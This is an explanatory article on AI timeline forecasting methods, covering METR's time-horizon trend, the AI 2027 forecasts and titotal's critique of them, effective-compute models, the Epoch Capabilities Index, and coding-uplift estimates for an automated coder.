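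The group also considered extrapolating revenue. Leading AI companies' combined revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1x annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gave this method some weight, but revenue trends often change, and nobody knows what level of revenue would indicate AGI.

The group trusted the METR trend only for a limited time into the future. Its rule of thumb, which it linked to Lindy's law, is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already run. METR's data start in 2019, so at the end of 2025 the group could extrapolate the trend to about 2032. The faster trend that began in 2024 was only two years old, so under the same rule the group could extrapolate it only to about 2028. The group's simulations run into the 2050s and beyond, but it acknowledged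 that they become less reliable the further they go.

Kokotajlo was "quite nervous" about relying so heavily on METR's trend. He would have preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up programmers' work, but nobody had measured it regularly. He also worried that METR would stop measuring horizons by 2027 because building and timing long tasks is so expensive.

### Testing the explanations

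Cotra's original median looked much too late by 2025, but that alone does not explain why forecasters abandoned compute. A late median can be corrected without a new method. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn, one of her critics in 2022, kept the biological anchors and changed the inputs he disagreed with. He got a median of 2036 for when developers could afford enough compute. By 2025, updated compute models gave dates around 2030.

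Part of that correction, in Crox's update of Davidson's model, came from lowering the compute requirement to fit what existing models could already do. The weak part of the compute model was its estimate of this requirement, which better statistics on chips and spending could not improve. This fits the changes forecasters made. Cotra's 2022 update mostly lowered the requirement, and the AI Futures Project replaced the brain as its basis.

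Supporters of the 2020 report could also say that it was never meant to give a precise date, as Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method very useful. A rough bound is enough to show that TAI could plausibly arrive this century, but not to predict whether AI will automate programming in 2028 or in 2032.

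The lack of suitable data explains more. Ngo had proposed a scale based on task length in 2023, but METR was the first to measure models on one. Finnveden extrapolated benchmarks as early as 2020, but none of his benchmarks tested long projects. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner still had to compare models with schoolchildren. The AI Futures Project adopted METR's measure within about a month of its publication, which suggests that it had wanted such a measure. Kokotajlo's preference for data on coding uplift also suggests that forecasters used the trends available even when they would have preferred others.

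New data would have been less useful if the target had still been very distant. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb gives a rough way to check this. Suppose the target is a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and horizons double every seven months:

- in March 2023, GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes, so the target was 6.7 years away on a trend only four years old;
- in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour, so the target was 4.3 years away on a trend six years old;
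- at the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's was about five hours, so the target was three years away on a trend almost seven years old.

By this rule, the extrapolation became reasonable around mid-2024, shortly before forecasters started making it. (METR's scale did not exist then, so the early figures are retrospective.) But the result depends on the target. Kokotajlo asked whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough to automate coding, or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed. If 100 years of work is about 200,000 hours, reaching that horizon from five hours takes 15 doublings. At the old rate that is almost nine years, longer than the trend had run. At the newer rate of one doubling every four months it is five years, but that trend was only two years old.

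In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research used a 170-day doubling time for task length to estimate that AI was four years from completing month-long tasks at 80% reliability. Like other forecasters, he wasn't very confident about extrapolating that far, because growth in compute would probably be slowing by then, while progress on long tasks might have accelerated.

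By early 2026 he had moved to much shorter timelines. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), also from Redwood Research, he put the chance of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%, up from about 15%. He raised his estimate because several models in a row had exceeded his expectations and because he had seen agents complete easily checked software projects that would take a person months or years. He had expected agents' time horizons on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, but they now looked closer to 20 times as long. Some of this evidence came from his own trials, and he reported that the agents often showed poor judgement.

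Reasoning models may be another reason for the change. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024, and the gains from these models are hard to capture by counting training compute. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, observed that the ECI had risen two to three times as fast since o1's release as before it, and that METR's doubling time had shortened from seven months to four since mid-2024.

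Reasoning models can explain only some of the change in method, because Ngo, Finnveden and Aschenbrenner had all moved towards capability-based forecasting before o1 came out, and METR's headline trend in March 2025 was still a seven-month doubling time. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten retrospective also treats the 2024 change as too small, on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude, to have caused much of Cotra's error. Reasoning models probably did more to bring forecasts forward after the switch than to cause it. They also made the new trend harder to extrapolate. Kokotajlo suspected that developers had sped it up by rapidly scaling reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. They could not keep up that pace once reinforcement learning took up most of their training compute, so he expected growth to slow.

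Forecasters also read and talk to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In 2022 Cotra listed her social circle among her possible sources of bias. Most people in it believed in short timelines, and for two years critics had often told her that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short. Most of the revisions in early 2026 also rely on the same few METR measurements. When Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) listed METR's new suite and newly tested models, including Opus 4.6, among the reasons.

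### Methods that did not change

Many forecasts still include a compute requirement. GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, sets one the way the 2020 report did and, like Davidson's model, adds the effect of AI on AI research. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034. Epoch AI also uses the newer approach in *AI in 2030*, which extrapolates progress on existing benchmarks and finds that AI would solve them by 2030. Some of these benchmarks test whether AI can write complex scientific software from a plain description.

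The AI Futures Project's own model is still based on effective compute. One of its developers explained in reply to a reader's comment that the model uses time horizons only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. Biological anchors could have provided that estimate instead.

Expert surveys and forecasting platforms rely on people's judgement, even when those people have trends in mind. The AI Futures Project gave surveys little weight because most experts don't seem to have thought much about the question, and their answers depend heavily on how it is worded. For example, a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

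The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, surveyed its current expert panel in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median arrival year for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding, and the medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

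Public forecasts on the website Metaculus give much earlier dates. Its question on "weakly general AI" requires a single system that can hold a convincing conversation, do well on language and mathematics tests and learn a difficult video game. Its question on the first general AI system also requires the system to get through a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as an AI, and to assemble a complicated model car.

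| Forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | An AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| GATE, median settings | AGI | 2034 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

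The 22-year gap between Kokotajlo's forecast and the expert panel's therefore reflects different milestones as well as disagreement about the speed of progress. An AI that replaced every programmer at a leading lab would meet his milestone. To meet the panel's, it would also have to outperform excellent lawyers, editors and accountants at their own jobs, and METR's trend provides almost no evidence about AI performance in those jobs.

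## From a time-horizon trend to a date

To get a date from the time-horizon trend, a forecaster needs the horizon AI has now, the horizon that counts as success, and the doubling time. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the horizons gives the number of doublings, and multiplying it by the doubling time gives the wait:

**wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)**

Suppose the best AI agent has an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours and the target is a working year of 2,000 hours. The target is 645 times as long, or about 9.3 doublings away. If horizons double every four months, as they have recently, agents will reach the target in 37 months. If horizons double every seven months, METR's original estimate, agents will take 65 months.

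Both answers assume that the doubling time stays the same. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less, they last 4, 3.6, 3.2 and 2.9 months and so on, and the agent reaches 2,000 hours after 25 months. These times form a geometric series, so n doublings take

**T × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)**

where T is the length of the first doubling and r is 0.9. As n increases, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T ÷ (1 − r), which here is 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon at that point, 15 months after it passes a working year.

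The table gives the wait in months from 3.1 hours to several targets:

| Target horizon | Doublings | Four months each | Seven months each | Four months, then 10% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 23 | 40 | 18 |
| 1 working year | 9.3 | 37 | 65 | 25 |
| 10 working years | 12.7 | 51 | 89 | 29 |
| 1,200 working years | 19.6 | 78 | 137 | 35 |

With four-month doublings, setting the target time horizon at 1,200 years instead of one month makes the forecast date 55 months later. On the superexponential curve, the difference is 17 months. A forecaster who expects constant doubling times therefore needs to justify the target more carefully than one who expects growth to accelerate.

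### Choosing the target

METR extrapolated its 2025 trend to a horizon of one working month, giving two reasons. Ngo had argued that a one-month AGI would outperform people at writing large applications and making scientific discoveries. New employees also start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might pick up the background knowledge a job requires. According to the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, AI would reach that horizon in 2030 on the trend since 2019 and in 2027 on the faster trend since 2024.

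People don't seem to have a time horizon in the sense that AI agents do, which makes it hard to use the human level as the target for the trend. When METR's contractors spent longer on a hard task, they usually did better, whereas agents' scores levelled off. Taken literally, METR's method gives the contractors a horizon of about one hour, because many of them gave up on long tasks. The AI Futures Project attributes this to their unwillingness to spend months on artificial tasks for limited pay. It thinks that people manage long projects by combining skills such as planning, remembering and learning, and that nobody knows which horizon would show that an AI has mastered them.

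In a January 2026 METR note on the limits of time horizons, a main author of the 2025 study called speculation about months-long or years-long horizons "fraught". METR's tasks are self-contained, but most projects that take people months involve working with others. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks in which the agent and a person exchange messages during the work, so its data can't distinguish these cases. Different reasonable ways of extending the suite to longer tasks could also produce quite different trends.

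A long time horizon doesn't translate directly into labour saved. Some work is worth handing to AI only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. If an AI's horizon doubles, people may need to step in half as often, but the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. To estimate a research speedup from a horizon, METR would need detailed records of how people spend their time when they work with AI.

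Horizons also depend on the type of work. They are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where an AI must operate a computer by sight. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 21 to 27 months at four months per doubling. Even if horizons for software and visual computer use grow equally fast, a date calculated from software tasks would be about two years too early for visual computer use.

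The note expresses more confidence in the long-run doubling time of six to seven months, and in the extrapolation to a one-month horizon in 2030, than in the horizon of any particular model.

### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

Suppose an AI becomes better than the best human programmers at tasks of every length, and can do anything they can do, however long it takes them. Its success rate then doesn't fall below 80% at any task length, so its 80% horizon is infinite. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so if AI reaches this point, horizons must at some stage grow faster than exponentially. METR made this argument in its 2025 paper, and the AI Futures Project relies on it heavily.

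The argument works only if horizons measure AI relative to people. METR instead scores whether an agent completes the task, and people also fail more often on longer tasks. An AI could beat every human team at century-long projects and still have a long but finite horizon, because it could fail most of those projects.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) answers this with a stricter definition of success. The AI must work as fast as a human programmer and use a proportionate share of computing power, so it gets more time and compute on longer tasks, which it could use to try again. For example, if human programmers worked 100 times as fast, they could make 100 attempts in the time normally allowed for one. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and they could tell when they had succeeded, they would complete the task 87% of the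 time. But this calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and repeated runs on METR's tasks are strongly correlated. The AI Futures Project thinks an infinite horizon is much more likely than a finite one but doesn't rule out the latter.

It also argues that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires getting better at planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes, which would help with nearly every long project. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that AI has already reached this stage on software tasks with easily checked results, because an agent that keeps noticing and fixing its own mistakes can work on a project of any length.

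Neither argument establishes when the acceleration begins. If horizons grew exponentially until they reached a year and only then accelerated, a forecast of when they will reach one month would not change. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, tried to estimate the timing by comparing how hard different doublings seemed to him. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less progress than the one before. Comparing the step from one week to four weeks with the step from one year to four years implied a 30% reduction per doubling. He made these estimates without checking how they would affect the forecast, but they come from his experience of coding projects, not from measurements.

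### The case for a plain exponential

A plain exponential fitted METR's 2025 data well, and the faster growth since 2024 may not be the start of a continuing acceleration. METR suggested that it could be a one-time gain from training models to act as agents, which would fade once developers had made the easy improvements. The AI Futures Project agrees that the recent speedup is weak evidence for superexponential growth and bases its case for it mainly on conceptual arguments.

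In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) doubts that longer tasks become easier to learn. Amateurs can often do a week-long job by following tutorials, but a year-long job usually takes someone with years of experience. Models learn from examples, and examples of long projects are rarer. In the discussion below the article, titotal added that on the AI Futures Project's curve, an AI would go from 1,000-year to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks. Compute, data and research labour would barely change in that time, so titotal asked what could cause such an improvement.

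This objection is strong against reading the last part of the curve literally, but weaker against extrapolating the curve to a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project calls its choice of function highly uncertain and says it found no better one that was similarly simple. According to METR's January note, changing the parameter for how fast doubling times shorten can move the arrival of an automated coder in the Project's later model from 2028 to 2050.

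### The April 2025 method

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which the AI Futures Project published with its *AI 2027* scenario, estimated when a leading AI company would have a *superhuman coder*. Coauthor Nikola Jurkovic worked at METR. To have a superhuman coder, the company would have to be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

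Their time-horizon method starts from the 15-minute 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and uses these estimates:

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Target 80% horizon (median) | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| 80% interval for the target | 1 month to 1,200 years | 16 hours to 2 working years |
| Initial doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that growth is exponential | 45% | 50% |
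| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |

Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about six months on a company's real work, measured against the best programmers. METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its contractors are slower than the best programmers, so he judged that the same AI would score about 10 years on an extended version of METR's suite, and he used that as his target.

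With the median inputs, Jurkovic's target is 10 doublings away. That takes 45 months if growth is exponential and 29 if it is superexponential, which puts the date in late 2028 or the second half of 2027. Lifland's target is 16.3 doublings away, which takes 73 or 37 months and puts the date in 2031 or 2028.

They then made three adjustments. They added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than they release. They also assumed that AI would speed up research as it improved. In the model, algorithmic progress already ran 1.1 times as fast because of AI, and Lifland's median estimate was that it would run 8.5 times as fast with a superhuman coder. Compute growth did not speed up, so the model averaged the two rates.

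Repeated simulations with random draws from these distributions gave a median of 2027 for both forecasters, with 80% intervals of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic. A second method, which estimated when AI would reach the top score on RE-Bench and then added time for the skills that benchmark doesn't test, gave 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. The forecasting company FutureSearch used that method with its own estimates and got 2032. Lifland's overall forecast, which allowed for influences outside the models, was 2030.

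### titotal's objections

Most of titotal's criticism concerns the superexponential curve, which the forecasters gave a 40% to 45% probability. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months from any starting horizon. Even a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a target of a trillion years would give a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. When one reader put a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds into the full simulation, the median moved only to 2035. The model also used single fixed values for the 10% reduction and the 15-minute starting horizon, though the 10% was one of its most influential numbers.

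To show how little the data constrained the curve, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's points. Each had three adjustable numbers, and they fitted about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 while the other was still at a few months. There were only 11 data points. A further comparison shows when six different assumptions would produce a superhuman coder:

| Assumption | 1.5-month target | 10-year target |
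|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Horizons level off at 10 hours | never | never |

titotal doesn't endorse any of these and offers no alternative forecast. Mid-2026 has since passed without a superhuman coder, so the most aggressive assumption has already failed.

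titotal also ran the model backward to compare it with the past. It implied that AI research in early 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The superexponential curve, once it included the research speedup, did not fit METR's older measurements. And a graph that the AI Futures Project had shared widely, labelled as the capability progression of its scenario, did not come from the model at all.

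### What the authors conceded

Lifland revised the model in May 2025, before the critique appeared. He added uncertainty about how fast doubling times shorten and let the acceleration begin later in some simulations, which moved the time-horizon method's median forecast to 2029. In its full reply, the AI Futures Project accepted several of titotal's points and paid $500 for them.

The most consequential mistake was in the research speedup. The code interpolated the total speed, which multiplied algorithmic progress by 3.06 halfway to a superhuman coder. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the extra speed, from 0.1 at the start to 7.5 at the end, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point. Correcting this delayed the median by nine months. This and other corrections, some from another critic, Peter Johnson, and some from the forecasters themselves, moved Lifland's median from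 August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The group also acknowledged an error in the shared graph. It had intended each doubling to take 15% less time, but the code applied the reduction to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. The resulting curve was higher in 2025 than the model's typical path. The group therefore argued that new measurements would have appeared to support its forecast more strongly if the graph had shown the typical path. It dropped the claim that shrinking delays between training and release were evidence of acceleration, and removed the RE-Bench calculation from its next model.

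It still defended superexponential growth and said that this case should have received more than 45% of the probability. It answered the nanosecond objection by arguing that doubling times should depend on the level of capability. If horizons double every 4.5 months at 15 minutes and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they must have doubled much more slowly when they were shorter. Extending the curve back to 15 nanoseconds takes about 36 doublings and gives an initial doubling time of about 16 years. A horizon starting there would take more than 160 years to become infinite, not 45 months.

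This answers the objection that the curve is absurd, but the forecast still depends on two uncertain numbers, the current doubling time and the rate at which it shortens. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, instead of 10% less, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months. By December 2025 the forecasters had also raised their estimate of the doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6 months.

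After the correction, the superexponential curve fits the past data well, though the AI Futures Project credits much of this to luck because it had not checked the fit before publishing. The exponential curve fits the oldest points worse. The AI Futures Project gives such checks limited weight, since METR's early measurements use different tasks from its later ones. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model must match past data. titotal thinks people shouldn't base important decisions on a model without strong evidence or theory behind it. The AI Futures Project replies that people have to make such decisions anyway, such as whether to start a long degree, and that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone.

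### Keeping score

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions to compare with events. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) gives each measure a pace, where 1x means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5x means it was half as fast. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027 would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and research staff, the report moves this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

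| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% coding time horizon | model path to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04x the pace |

The time-horizon score was only 0.66x against the faulty graph. The 1.04x figure does not support the disputed superexponential curve over an exponential one, because the data came too early to tell them apart. Starting from 15 minutes with a 4.5-month doubling time, the exponential curve reaches 51 minutes after eight months and the superexponential one reaches 54. By the end of 2026 they reach about 5 and 12 hours, respectively. Even that gap is smaller than the uncertainty in some of METR's measurements, such as the one for Claude Opus 4.5.

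AI's estimated effect on the speed of research software work was well behind the scenario, which has AI speeding up this work 1.9 times by the end of 2026. Much of the shortfall came from a starting estimate that was too high. In a randomised trial, METR found that AI tools from early 2025 had made experienced open-source developers slower, so the forecasters lowered their estimate for that period. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old one for the start of the year. A survey of Anthropic's technical staff later found a median coding speedup of 2x, but the forecasters expect a much smaller effect on research as a whole, because researchers also have to wait for computing power.

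By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. AI's effect on software work and public concern about AI, as measured by the survey they had chosen to track, still lagged behind the scenario. China's government had not merged its leading AI projects, as it does in the scenario. The update also listed the unknown target horizon and the disagreement about superexponential growth as major weaknesses of time-horizon forecasting, and gave more weight to the speedup in programmers' work.

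Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that one measure, AI's contribution to the speed of progress, was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They based this on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with 1.3x to 3x plausible, and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the increase. All of the forecasters now expect AI that could replace a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before this, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

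The new estimate comes from one company, Anthropic, which redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress, but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of research tasks AI reliably completes inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would imply.

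## Models that set the compute requirement from capability data

The April 2025 method extrapolated the trend in time horizons over calendar time, then adjusted the result for AI's help with research. By the end of that year, the AI Futures Project had replaced it with the AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The new model is closer to Cotra's, in that the supply of effective compute grows until it passes a requirement. But it sets the requirement from a trend in measured capability, which the group considered better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

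The model's first milestone is an *automated coder*, meaning AI good enough that a leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To make this calculable, the modellers compare a present-day company that has human programmers but no AI with the same company if it had no human programmers and used up to 5% of its compute to run the AI. The AI is an automated coder if the second company codes as fast as the first.

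### From compute and staff to a date

The calculation has seven steps:

1. The modellers project the leading company's compute and human staff year by year. Some of the compute trains models, some runs experiments and some runs AI agents.
2. The model combines the work of human programmers and AI agents into one quantity of coding labour. As the agents improve, they take over a growing share of coding tasks.
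3. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run. Its *research taste*, meaning its skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results, determines how much it gains from each one.
4. This research effort raises software efficiency, so that the same training compute produces a more capable model. Each further improvement takes more effort than the last.
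5. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute.
6. METR's measurements link effective compute to time horizon.
7. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that an automated coder would have, finds the effective compute that goes with it, and reads off the year in which the company reaches that amount.

Higher effective compute also makes the AI agents better programmers and researchers, which speeds up further progress. The modellers run the calculation many times with random draws for the uncertain inputs, which gives a distribution of dates.

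METR's own extrapolation predicts time horizons from the date alone, so it implicitly assumes that everything behind the trend will keep growing as before. The trend can instead be expressed in terms of effective compute. As a simplified example, suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude (OOM) a year, half from physical compute and half from software, and time horizons double every four months. Each OOM then brings three doublings. Going from a horizon of 3.1 hours to one of a working year takes 9.3 doublings, or 3.1 OOM.

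| Physical compute, OOM per year | Software, OOM per year | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.1 years |
| 0.25 (companies run short of chips, money or power) | 0.5 | 4.1 years |
| 0.5 | 1.0 (AI doubles the pace of software progress) | 2.1 years |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.5 years |

A calendar trend gives 3.1 years in all four cases. In the full model, the growth rates also change from year to year, and each doubling of the horizon can take less effective compute than the one before.

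### Why the new model gave later dates

With Lifland's median inputs, the April 2025 model put a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than an automated coder, in January 2027. The December model put it in December 2031. The group attributes about two of the five years to AI speeding up research less before that milestone. They had not noticed that the April model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. If improvements get harder to find, the doubling speeds up progress only temporarily. The April model had also exaggerated how much early AI agents would help, partly because of the interpolation error that the group corrected after titotal's critique.

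The other three years come in roughly equal parts from new estimates of how time horizons grow, slower projected growth in the company's compute and staff, and counting experiment compute as an input to research. Experiment compute matters because a company whose programmers work ten times as fast still has to wait for its experiments to run.

The group says these changes to the model moved its forecasts more than new evidence did. A later correction to the equations could move them just as far, which is a reason for caution about any single date from the model. Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for an automated coder, but he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he might have missed and a possible shortage of training data.

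The forecast still depends heavily on the shape of the time-horizon curve. Kokotajlo's inputs, which include superexponential growth, gave 2029. Switching to plain exponential growth and leaving everything else unchanged gave 2034. Plain exponential growth at the faster rate of recent years, doubling about every four months, gave 2030.

After the automated coder, the model's next milestone is a *superhuman AI researcher*, which can replace the human researchers as well as the programmers. How soon it follows depends largely on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments. Once AI does the coding, the company runs short of compute for experiments and can speed up only by choosing better ones. Better taste produces better models, which have better taste, but new ideas also become harder to find. In the December model's median case, the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the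 gains from taste. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, each doubling would take less time than the last, and progress would accelerate even without more compute.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The forecasters later began to display the model's progress on a broader scale than METR's tasks, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI calculates the index with item response theory, the method that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's data. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which measures how sharply scores on it rise with capability:

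**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))**

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all of these numbers together from a large table of scores. No model has to take every benchmark, because models that took both an old benchmark and a harder new one link the two. The scale can therefore continue after models master the older benchmarks, as long as someone keeps adding harder ones.

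The index's units are arbitrary, so a score of 161 alone doesn't show whether an AI could replace a company's programmers. A forecaster who extrapolates the index still has to find out which score corresponds to that milestone.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project modeled the index as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. It set the line so that the level of effective compute at the time gave a score of 161 and its growth rate gave 15 points a year. If effective compute is growing by one order of magnitude (OOM) a year, each OOM adds 15 points and each doubling adds about 4.5. A slowdown to 0.75 OOMs a year would cut the index's growth to about 11 points a year.

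A straight line is the natural choice for relating the index to the logarithm of effective compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues made the same assumption in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* when they estimated algorithmic progress, and it matches the common pattern in which each tenfold increase in compute brings a similar improvement. It also lets the forecasters convert between the index and effective compute without adding more uncertain inputs.

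The data only weakly support a linear relationship between the index and effective compute. Both have grown fairly steadily, and any two quantities that grow steadily will fall on a straight line when plotted against each other. The index also sped up after OpenAI released o1 in 2024. Either effective compute began to grow faster, or each OOM began to add more points to the index. A modeller cannot easily tell which, because improving software efficiency means reaching the same capability with less training compute, and someone has to decide what counts as the same capability. The project gives this as a reason for showing the index by default. It also calls the idea that one number for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught", since training now has several stages that contribute in different ways.

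### Coding uplift

The forecasters could measure the trend in time horizons but had no clear target for it. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two alternatives, coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers) and revenue. They now give uplift the most weight, partly because they are much less uncertain about the uplift that goes with an automated coder than about the time horizon.

Their simplest version has three inputs, for which Kokotajlo's median estimates were:

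- an uplift of 2x in August 2026;
- a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one;
- an uplift of 20x when an automated coder arrives.

Subtracting 1 from the uplift gives the speed that AI adds, because an uplift of 1x means AI gives no help. At 2x, AI adds as much speed as the engineers have without it, and at 20x it adds 19 times that amount. The added speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months. Uplift would pass 3x in January 2027, 5x in June, 9x in November and 17x in April 2028, and reach 20x in May 2028.

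AI able to replace a company's programmers would speed them up by a factor of 20 rather than 2 if the company kept them, because they would do only the work that AI does worst. If AI finishes 95% of the work in almost no time and people do the other 5%, the team works about 20 times as fast as it would without AI. The AI could still be only about as good as the programmers overall, because without them its weakest tasks would hold it up. The full model's median speedup at the milestone is 32x. The forecasters think the true figure is a little lower, since a company can use AI for coding tasks that AI does less efficiently than people.

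Choosing 32x instead of 20x delays the date by three and a half months. Choosing a time horizon of 1,200 years instead of one month delays it by 55 months if horizons double every four months.

The full model uses uplift somewhat differently. It already calculates coding labour from the work of humans and agents, based on how much AI helps today, how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed, and how capable AI must be to do them all. When the forecasters use time horizon or revenue, they get the required capability from that trend. When they use uplift, they enter its current doubling time, and the model calculates the required capability from that.

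The full model's uplift grows almost exponentially at first and then faster than exponentially as the automated coder's arrival gets closer, because the share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. The forecasters let this curve run past 100% of today's tasks because, if it levelled off at exactly 100%, humans would always do some important tasks better, which they consider unrealistic. So the uplift method also includes a form of superexponential growth, but its forecast date depends on that growth much less than the time-horizon method's does.

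### How much AI speeds up coding now

The starting value has the worst evidence of the three inputs. These are the sources that Kokotajlo considered, with the dates that each would give if his other two estimates stayed the same:

| Evidence | Uplift | Months to 20x | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR study, lower figure | 1.04x | 44 | spring 2030 |
| METR study, higher figure | 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
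| Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate | 1.7x | 24 | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2x | 21 | May 2028 |
| Survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 4x | 13 | September 2027 |

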